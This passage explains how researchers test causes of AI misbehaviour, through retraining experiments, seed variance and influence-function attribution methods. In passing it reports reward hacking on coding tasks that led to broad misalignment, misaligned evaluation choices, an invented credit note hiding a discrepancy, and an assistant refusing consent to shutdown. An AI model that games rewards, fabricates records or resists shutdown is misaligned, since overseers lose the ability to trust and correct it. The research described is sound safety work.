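Fine-tuning experiments need relatively little compute because they start from a finished model. Testing the influence of pretraining data usually means pretraining again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether models behave badly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processing time on H100s, which are processors widely used for AI.

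The researchers trained one model on ordinary web data. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All four models then answered questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions.

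| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Synthetic documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

When the suspected cause is ordinary text about AI, the probability of the behaviour on the covered scenarios is 0.45 with that text in the training data (p1) and 0.31 with it filtered out (p0). The probability ratio (PR) is about 1.5 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0.31. The filter removed favourable and neutral discussions of AI as well as frightening ones, so these figures measure their combined effect.

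The ranking changed after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Documents that make a behaviour more common in a partly trained model can therefore make it less common in the final one. An investigator has to complete every later training stage in both the original run and the rerun without the suspected cause before comparing the two.

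Tice and colleagues also used forks, adding the synthetic documents only late in training. After the later stages, the model trained on text about aligned AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. A model trained on a tenth as much of this text, in a short extra stage after pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, that extra stage took only about 40 processor-hours. Late forks can therefore test with little compute whether adding a kind of text can change behaviour, though they can't show what would have happened without text that was in the training data from the beginning.

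Each condition had only one full pretraining run, because more seeds were too expensive. The reported error bars cover variation between question wordings, not between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be due to chance.

A dose-response experiment, which varies the amount of the suspected cause, can strengthen the case for it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections of about 8 million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones. The share of unsafe outputs was 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures, 20.6% with 1.2%, 25.5% with 5% and 26.4% with 9.6%. Repeating the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% runs with a second seed changed the results by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

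These rates come from a test in which nine in ten prompts were designed to elicit unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe. For the collection with 1.2% unsafe pictures, PR is 1.24 and FAR is 0.19, so most of the unsafe outputs would have occurred without those pictures. A picture's effect also depended on the rest of the collection. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million.

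### How much runs differ by chance

The two seeds for the image generator agreed closely, but other behaviours vary much more between runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and it became broadly misaligned. They then tested whether the model would stay well behaved if they first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable. It became more misaligned. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with them.

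Runs with identical data differed by up to 0.18. Averages can hide such differences. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misalignment appeared at very different times in reinforcement learning runs with different seeds. For most of the protective methods tested, at least one run became broadly misaligned. A developer who trained only one model with such a method could have judged it a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

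Even stable measures have occasional outliers. Only two runs in the experiments by van der Wal and colleagues had loss spikes, both among the ten at the largest size. Their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. If one run in five is an outlier like these, a comparison of two single runs has a 36% chance of including at least one.

### Why replays can't replace training runs

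A developer needs to train more than one model without the suspected cause, even though replaying the incident thousands of times with a single model would take much less compute. To see why, suppose the developer trains R models by one recipe and replays the incident n times with each. Model i shows the behaviour at a true rate pᵢ. Let σ_B² be the variance of these rates between models. The observed rate for model i also differs from pᵢ by chance, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Let σ_W² be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the models.

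The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add. Averaging over R independent models divides both by R:

Var(estimated rate) = σ_B²/R + σ_W²/(R × n)

Averaging divides the between-run variance by the number of runs and the sampling variance by the total number of replays, so more replays per run reduce only the sampling term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly splits the variance of test scores into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question.

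In the credit note example, four in ten models have a rate of 0.03 in a month with a gap, and we assume the rest have a rate of zero. The recipe's average rate is therefore 0.012. The variance between models, σ_B², is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.03² = 0.000216, and the average variance within a model, σ_W², is 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.01164. The standard error of an estimate is the square root of its variance.

| Models trained | Replays per model | Total replays | Standard error of the rate |
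|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0147 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0147 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0018 |

With one model, the standard error is larger than the rate itself, and running a hundred times as many replays does not visibly reduce it. The developer would get a very precise estimate of that model's rate, which is either 0.03 or zero, and neither is the recipe's rate. Spreading the same 10,000 replays over 100 models reduces the standard error by a factor of eight.

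Forks add a third level of variation, because σ_B² splits into variation that arises before the fork and variation that arises after it. Running more forks from the same checkpoint reduces only the uncertainty from the later variation. The earlier variation matters if the developer wants to know what the recipe tends to produce, but not if the question is about that checkpoint.

The developer needs both groups of runs to compare p1 with p0, and the variances of the two estimates add. Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the error if a seed that leads to a high rate in one group tends to do so in the other. Speck and Shepard found almost no such correlation in their main comparison, so pairing the runs barely reduced the error.

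The number of runs also limits the statistical evidence. Jose and Stastny report p = 0.008 for two groups whose scores didn't overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and 1/126 is about 0.008, so this test could not have given a smaller value with those group sizes, however many replays were added.

### How many runs are enough

With one run per condition, a developer can't measure the variation between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls varying the seed too expensive for large models and instead measures how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. That is useful for comparing benchmarks, but the checkpoints all come from the same run, so they can't show whether another seed would have produced a different model. Error bars based on test questions also miss the variation between training runs, which in *Thinking in a Low-Resource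 Language* (2026) was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

The number of runs required depends heavily on the measure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares speech-recognition systems by how evenly they serve different groups of speakers. It calculates that detecting a given difference in fairness between two systems would take between 1 and 94 seeds per system. It warns that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because it estimates the variation from just six runs.

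For the credit note, suppose again that 20% of models trained with the flawed verifier invent a document during a simulated year, compared with 5% of those trained with a sound one. With one simulated year per model, a standard calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 75 models in each group. For models as small as Speck and Shepard's, those 150 runs would take about 1,500 hours of machine time. If each run needed as much computation as one of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, they would take 3 million processor-hours. Forking the runs from a model saved just before reinforcement learning would avoid most of that computation.

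Developers can learn more from each run by testing several suspected causes together. For example, they could train equal numbers of models with only the flawed verifier, with only the invented paperwork in their demonstrations, with both faults and with neither. Every model then helps to estimate both effects and any interaction between them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this kind of design to test several changes to a training recipe in 16 combinations, with two seeds for most of them. Its estimate of the noise was 0.0102 nats with one seed but 0.0036 with repeated runs, so relying on the first figure could have hidden real effects.

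A retraining experiment can only test causes that somebody already suspects. A developer can list a few stages of training and a few dozen datasets, and perhaps afford to rerun training without the most suspicious ones. Testing each of a million documents this way would take at least a million runs.

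## How do influence functions trace an output to training examples?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output without retraining the model to test each one. They usually use one trained model or a few. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the work since then.

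### One example with slightly less weight

The derivation starts from a model whose training has finished perfectly. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has weights θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples. If the weights are at the lowest point of J, its gradient there is zero:

∇J(θ) = 0

Now give one example z slightly less weight, by subtracting δ times its loss from the average. The lowest point moves by a small amount Δθ, to a place where:

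∇J(θ + Δθ) − δ∇L(z, θ + Δθ) = 0

To find Δθ, we need to know how quickly the gradient of J changes as the weights move. The Hessian, H, contains this information. It is a table with one entry for each pair of weights, and it describes the curvature of the loss. For a small movement, the gradient of J changes from zero to about HΔθ, while the gradient of L hardly changes. So HΔθ is about δ∇L(z, θ), and solving for Δθ gives:

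Δθ ≈ δH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The inverse appears because curvature limits how far a given push can move the weights. The same push moves the weights a quarter as far in a direction with curvature 4 as in one with curvature 1, and four times as far in a direction with curvature 0.25.

The last step is to choose an output f, such as the log-probability of the invented credit note, and multiply Δθ by the gradient of f. Each example supplies 1/N of the average loss, so removing z completely means setting δ to 1/N:

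Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add up the results. If Δf is negative, removing the document would make the credit note less probable, so the document supported it. An investigator can calculate Δf for every document and rank the documents by it.

### A model with a single weight

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number m that has to be close to all of them. If the loss on each number x is ½(m − x)², the best m is the mean, 4. At that point, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Since δ is ¼, the influence estimate is that removing the 10 changes m by −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

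| Example removed | Gradient | Estimated change in m | Exact change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

Every estimate is three-quarters of the exact change. As the weight of the 10 falls by δ, the best m is exactly 4 − 6δ/(1 − δ), whereas the influence function gives the straight line 4 − 6δ. It omits the factor of 1 − δ because it uses the original Hessian, which doesn't include the drop in curvature as the weight falls. Each of the four examples supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing one moves m further than the influence function estimates. With a million examples, this error would be about one part in a million.

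Multiplying by the gradient of the output adds another straight-line approximation. Suppose the output is the model's loss on the number 3, which is 0.5 when m is 4. Its gradient is 1, so the estimated change in loss after removing the 10 is −1.5. That would make the loss −1, which is impossible for a squared error. Removing the 10 actually moves m from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3, so the loss doesn't change.

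### Curvature for billions of weights

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian of a model that size would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They replaced it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never gives negative curvature. They also used damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, because dividing by a curvature close to zero would produce enormous scores.

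EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the curvature matrix in a form that is practical to invert. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs, so the matrix splits into two factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that the factors define.

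EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and far faster when there were several queries. LiSSA is an older method that may need thousands of steps for each query. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error should be much smaller than LiSSA's in large models, but their calculation assumes that EK-FAC's directions are correct and that its only errors are in the curvature along them.

Every candidate document still needs its own gradient, and calculating these for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which can exclude documents related to it by meaning alone. The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences for many queries at once.

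*TRAK* (2023) reduces computation by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers. It does this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. TRAK assumes that a network's output changes linearly with its weights, so that a known formula for simpler models can estimate the effect of leaving out an example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines these approximations separately and finds that the correlation between estimated and true influence drops quickly as the gradients are shortened further.

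### Following the training run

EK-FAC and TRAK use only the finished weights, whereas TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses checkpoints saved during training. One training step on example z moves the weights θ by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. This changes the loss on a test text by about −η∇L(test, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ). TracIn adds up these products over the checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, but it assumes that the effect of each step survives the rest of training. Speck and Shepard's models learned a passage from one exposure and had apparently lost it by the end of training, yet TracIn would still count the early drop in loss.

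Unrolled differentiation calculates how much of each step's effect survives. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use this formula for the effect of removing z from step s of a run with T steps:

Δloss ≈ η_s ∇L(test, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z, θ_s)

Each factor in the square brackets is the share of the disturbance that remains after one later step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step leaves 90%, so about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains after the same 50 steps.

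To keep the computation manageable, Wang and colleagues approximate the curvature at each step from the gradients of individual examples. In a model with 410 million parameters, the average influence of a batch was high at the very start of training, low for a long period and higher again towards the end. Their formula also implies that a document loses influence when later batches contain similar documents, because the model learns much the same thing from them.

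*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly instead of approximating it. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through every training step to find how the output would respond to a small change in each example's weight. The algorithm comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied such calculations to models with up to 2 billion parameters. One backward pass scores every training example, but only for one output, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

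MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight have regular, predictable effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by starting MAGIC after a few hundred training steps, but it then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. MAGIC also keeps the random seed fixed, so it estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different training data, not how models trained the same way with different seeds would turn out on average.

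| Method | What it uses | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Finished weights | Training reached a minimum, and layers are independent |
| TRAK | Finished weights of several models | Outputs change in a straight line as weights move |
| TracIn | Checkpoints | The effect of each step lasts until the end |
| Unrolled differentiation | Gradients and approximate curvature throughout training | The change is small, and the approximate curvature is accurate |
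| MAGIC | The exact training run | Training is smooth, and the change is small |

### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

Researchers usually measure an attribution method's accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. They delete a random subset of the training examples, such as 1%, retrain the model and record its loss on a test example, then repeat this for many random subsets. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the deleted examples to predict the change in loss. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded losses. It is 1 if the method ranks all the deletions correctly and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

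With 1% of the data deleted, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 at predicting the effects of fine-tuning data, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests with 300 retrained models for each deletion size. MAGIC scored 0.91 on an image classifier with 1% of the data deleted and 0.78 with 5% deleted. On a language model with 92 million parameters, it scored above 0.99 in both cases, but those tests covered only fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. The results for Gemma-2B also concern fine-tuning, so none of these scores establishes that MAGIC works for pretraining a language model.

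Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to explain many outputs. A single backward pass can handle any weighted combination of outputs, so they estimated the influences on 500 outputs from 100 well-chosen combinations. This took a fifth of the backward passes, but accuracy fell by about half. With 1% of the data deleted, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.45 for the image classifier and from above 0.99 to 0.55 for the language model.

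Rank correlation ignores the size of the predicted change. Predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them beside MAGIC's. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which documents to include in a retraining test, but calculating a probability ratio, as in Chou and colleagues' wildfire study, also requires the size of the change.

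### What influence functions found in large models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as Anglican bishops in America. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

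Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the research, describes this increasing abstraction as perhaps its most striking result. When the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the English sequences that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, considerably more strongly in larger models. Surprisingly, a sequence had almost no influence if words related to the answer came before words related to the prompt.

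Influence was unevenly distributed, but no single sequence dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7, but scores above 0.1 were rare.

We can convert such a score into a probability ratio (PR) by treating the sequence as the suspected cause. If removing the sequence would lower the answer's log-probability by s, the PR is e^s and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − e^(−s). In another query, an assistant rejects a proposal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness. The top sequence scored 0.681 in the smallest model, for a PR of about 2 and a FAR of 0.49. In the largest model, the top sequence scored 0.126, for a PR of 1.13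 and a FAR of 0.12. If the scores are right, the top sequence accounted for about half the answer's probability in the smallest model and about an eighth in the largest. These figures apply to the exact wording of the answer, not to every answer that rejects the proposal.

The answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, whereas Grosse and colleagues analysed smaller pretrained models. Their results may explain how a pretrained model became able to write such an answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. The thematic matches in the largest model are unlikely to be due to chance, but a document can resemble an answer without having caused it, and retraining models of this size to check would have been too expensive.

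### A different question from retraining

Grosse and colleagues judged EK-FAC accurate, but it did no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. The two studies used different models and data. They also differed in how they tested the estimates: Ilyas and Engstrom compared them with the results of retraining, while Grosse and colleagues compared them with a quantity from an earlier paper, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022).

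The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three measures of the effect. For the first, they retrained without the example from the original starting weights. For the second, they continued training from the finished weights without the example. The third was the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which starts from the finished weights and raises the loss on the deleted example, with penalties for changing the weights or the network's other predictions. The table gives the correlations for five networks that classify handwritten digits.

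| Network | Retraining from the start | Training on from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be clearly different from zero. All five correlations with the PBRF are that strong, but only three of the ten correlations with further training are, and one of those three is negative.

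An influence function therefore estimates how the finished model would change if it partly forgot an example while otherwise staying as similar as possible. This change is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Estimating it is closer to a storyline study in climate science, which holds the weather pattern fixed, than to a counterfactual training run. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can be more useful than the effect of retraining without the example. If training stopped early, a further round without the example changes the model mainly because it has trained for longer. The PBRF also works well for finding mislabelled data. But a developer who asks whether a document caused an incident wants to know about a run that never included the document, and the PBRF doesn't describe that run.

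The original formula still has a poor reputation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that it performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a more realistic basis. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame errors in the approximate curvature and fine-tuning that may not have converged. They also argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour, which fits Speck and Shepard's results.

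### Groups, outliers and the order of training

Adding up the scores of several examples can give the wrong total even when there is a single minimum. In the one-weight model, the estimates for removing the 3 and the 10 add up to −1.25, which would move m from 4 to 2.75. Removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5, twice the estimate. The exact effects of removing each number separately don't add up to −2.5 either. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became sharply worse as they removed more examples, and MAGIC also becomes less accurate as a larger share of the data is removed. A behaviour often depends on thousands of similar documents, so an investigator would want to know the effect of removing them all.

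Examples with a high loss can dominate the rankings. In the one-weight model, the 10 has the largest score for every possible output, because the scores are always the same four estimated changes in m, multiplied by a single number that depends on the output. A garbled or mislabelled document in a language model's training data can also have a large gradient, and so rank highly for unrelated queries. Some methods prevent this by rescaling every gradient to the same length, but this discards real information, since an example with a large gradient does move the weights further. Grosse and colleagues had a related problem with sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens. Many of these sequences seemed irrelevant to the query, so the researchers set them aside without knowing whether they were errors or real influences.

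The finished weights also contain no direct record of when an example appeared in training. Wang and colleagues point out that an influence function gives two copies of a document the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. Their results suggest that the two copies could have had very different effects.

Training in several stages causes a deeper problem. The derivation assumes that the finished weights minimise a single average loss, but a model that has gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't minimise the loss of any one stage. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a method called SOURCE that addresses this by combining influence functions with approximate unrolling. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because reducing the weight of a recorded action can show how the model would have learned from the other recorded actions, but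 not which actions the altered model would have taken instead. In the credit note case, a sound verifier would have changed both the scores and the later attempts, so reweighting the old attempts would capture only part of the difference.

### How far the methods agree

When two methods attribute an output to different documents, an investigator needs to know whether such disagreement is normal. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families. One family uses gradients and includes a simple influence function. The other three compare texts by the model's internal states, by separate embedding models (which turn a text into numbers that reflect its meaning) or by shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each and scored 1,000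 documents for every combination.

Rankings from the two families of methods, gradient and embedding, had negligible correlation. Methods within a family agreed only moderately on overall rankings, and embedding methods agreed with each other most. The pattern was similar across models and datasets, so it probably doesn't depend on one unusual model.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other embeddings. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents even when their overall rankings don't match. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative,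 so a method that ranks documents in the opposite order counts as a perfect predictor. An accuracy of 75% could therefore mean that two methods agree on three pairs in four or disagree on three in four.

Examples from the comparison suggest why the families differ. The word-matching method BM25 often linked documents because they shared a standard prompt template. Gradient methods, embedding methods and a method based on internal states sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. These texts differ in subject, but in both the assistant explains a limit instead of completing a task. For an invented credit note, one method might therefore pick out documents about credit notes, and another documents in which someone hides a discrepancy.

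Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, a risk that Chou and colleagues' wildfire models also posed. Agreement between methods wouldn't prove an attribution correct, since two methods can share the same error. The comparison included no retraining and left out EK-FAC, TRAK and MAGIC, so it doesn't show which method is most accurate. A developer would still have to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model and replay the incident before concluding that those documents caused it.

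## Do influence estimates hold across training runs?

An influence estimate usually comes from a single trained model. If the developer had used another random seed, the same calculation might have ranked different documents highest. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining also produces a new model with its own random variation, and those documents may have mattered only to the old one.

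### How much the scores change

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated influence scores as random variables. They found that noise from the starting weights and batch composition often hid the influence of an individual example. For a few pairs of training and test examples, the influence was consistent despite the noise, and they advise trusting the scores only in such cases.

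Very small changes to training can alter an example's influence score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. When they repeated training with several seeds, the examples ranked most influential by influence functions, TRAK and TracIn differed considerably between runs.

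Scores can differ between runs and still be correct, because an image may really matter more in one run than in another. Wang and colleagues had already found that influence depends on when an example appears in training. But a score that is correct for only one run is a poor guide to what will happen after retraining.

Reinforcement learning adds more variation, because the model produces its own training data. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten demonstrations started the habit, and a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning strengthened it. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which retraining without the rewarded attempts weakened the habit on all three seeds, while removing equally many random attempts had no effect.

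Nautiyal then tried to use gradients to pick out texts containing the planted word, after adjusting for how fluent each text was. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is a control that ranks texts by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour.

| Seed | Test prompts that produced the planted word | Score using gradient direction | Score using gradient size only |
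|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All three runs had identical settings, yet gradient direction did no better than guessing on seed 0 and beat the control only on seed 1. When Nautiyal generated new texts from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is consistent with guessing. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from which texts the model happened to write. A researcher with only one run could have concluded either that direction does better than guessing or that it does not.

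Other results are more encouraging. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how stable attributions were across seeds and checkpoints for models that make predictions from tables of data. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions and 0.78 for TRAK, rising to 0.91 and 0.84 when the researchers summed the scores of examples from the same source. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces components inside language models to training examples, reports highly consistent rankings across seeds. That test concerned incidental randomness in the pipeline, which may be less than the variation from retraining the model.

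### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make this variation part of the definition of influence. Training draws one model from a distribution of models that the same data could have produced. Let m be a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a particular text. The influence of an example z is the difference between two distributions of m:

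Influence(z) = Δ(m across runs with z, m across runs without z)

Climate scientists make the same kind of comparison between their factual and counterfactual ensembles. The symbol Δ stands for any measure of the difference, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three:

- the change in the mean of m
- the change in its variance, or how much removing z widens or narrows the spread between runs
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other

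To calculate the Wasserstein distance when each run is measured by a single number, we can take equal numbers of runs with and without z, sort each group from lowest to highest, and pair the runs by rank. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between paired values.

These measures can pick out different examples. In a regression problem with a handful of training points, removing one point changed the networks' average prediction at a test position the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. The neighbour had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance, and a ranking by the mean would have understated its importance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement while hardly changing its mean.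 Retraining without those digits had the predicted effect.

To see how often the rankings differ, the researchers took 20 random subsets of the data, each a tenth of the total, and trained 50 models without each one. The top tenth of subsets by mean shared 8% of its members with the top tenth by variance on one dataset, and 11% on another. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. These figures are averages over many test examples, but they are rough because each top tenth contained only two subsets.

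### One run or the average of many

Even with the same seed, a tiny change to the training data can produce a quite different model. If the batch size is fixed, deleting one example can also shift when every later example appears in training.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether influence functions are better at predicting one training run or the average of many. They trained ten image classifiers with different seeds on 50,000 pictures, then used influence functions to choose 5,000 pictures to remove. In one version, each model had its own removal list and was retrained with its original seed. In the other, all ten models shared a list based on their average scores. If the estimates were accurate for individual runs, the separate lists should have worked at least as well as the shared one. Both versions improved accuracy, but the shared list improved it more on average.

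This is awkward for someone investigating an incident, who wants to know what happened to one particular model. Influence functions seem to be more informative about the training recipe than about any single model it produces. MAGIC is better suited to questions about one model, where a developer can use it.

Some of the method's apparent failures also look different when results are averaged over runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed one example at a time from a small dataset on the strength of concrete and retrained with 500 seeds. Predictions from unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the results of retraining for individual models, but the correlation approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds. The effect of one example was real but far smaller than the variation between runs. They tested only four removed examples, however, so the 90% figure is uncertain.

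Retraining experiments on image generators also support the distributional view. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a generator after removing the pictures that their method scored highest. The resulting models shifted further, and in a more consistent direction, than models retrained after removing the same number of pictures at random.

### Why influence functions describe a distribution

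The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the formula without that assumption. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step.

Let r be the response, the rate at which the weights move as we reduce the example's weight. For a model with one weight, learning rate η, curvature h and an example whose gradient is g, each training step updates the response roughly as follows:

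new r = (1 − ηh) × old r + ηg

The first term is what remains of the earlier disturbance, and the second is the new push. If η is 0.1, h is 0.5 and g is 2, r rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.39 and 0.57 in the first three steps, and reaches about 3.7 after 50. It settles at 4, where each step removes as much of the old disturbance as the new push adds. That value is g/h, the example's gradient divided by the curvature, which is the influence function for one weight.

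This calculation allows each run to settle in a different minimum. The influence function calculated at that minimum estimates how the run's weights would shift if the example were left out of training. A researcher can apply these estimated shifts to many trained models to get an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced.

The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, that training settles at a minimum, and that the example does not push the weights in directions where the loss is completely flat. Influence functions miss any part of the weights' response that lies in those flat directions. In a small regression test, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 90% late in training. Most finished language models are further from meeting these conditions than the regression model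 was.

The approximation is also weaker for changes in variance. In the tests with random subsets, only unrolled differentiation predicted these changes adequately. No version of influence functions did, despite the method's success with handwritten digits.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

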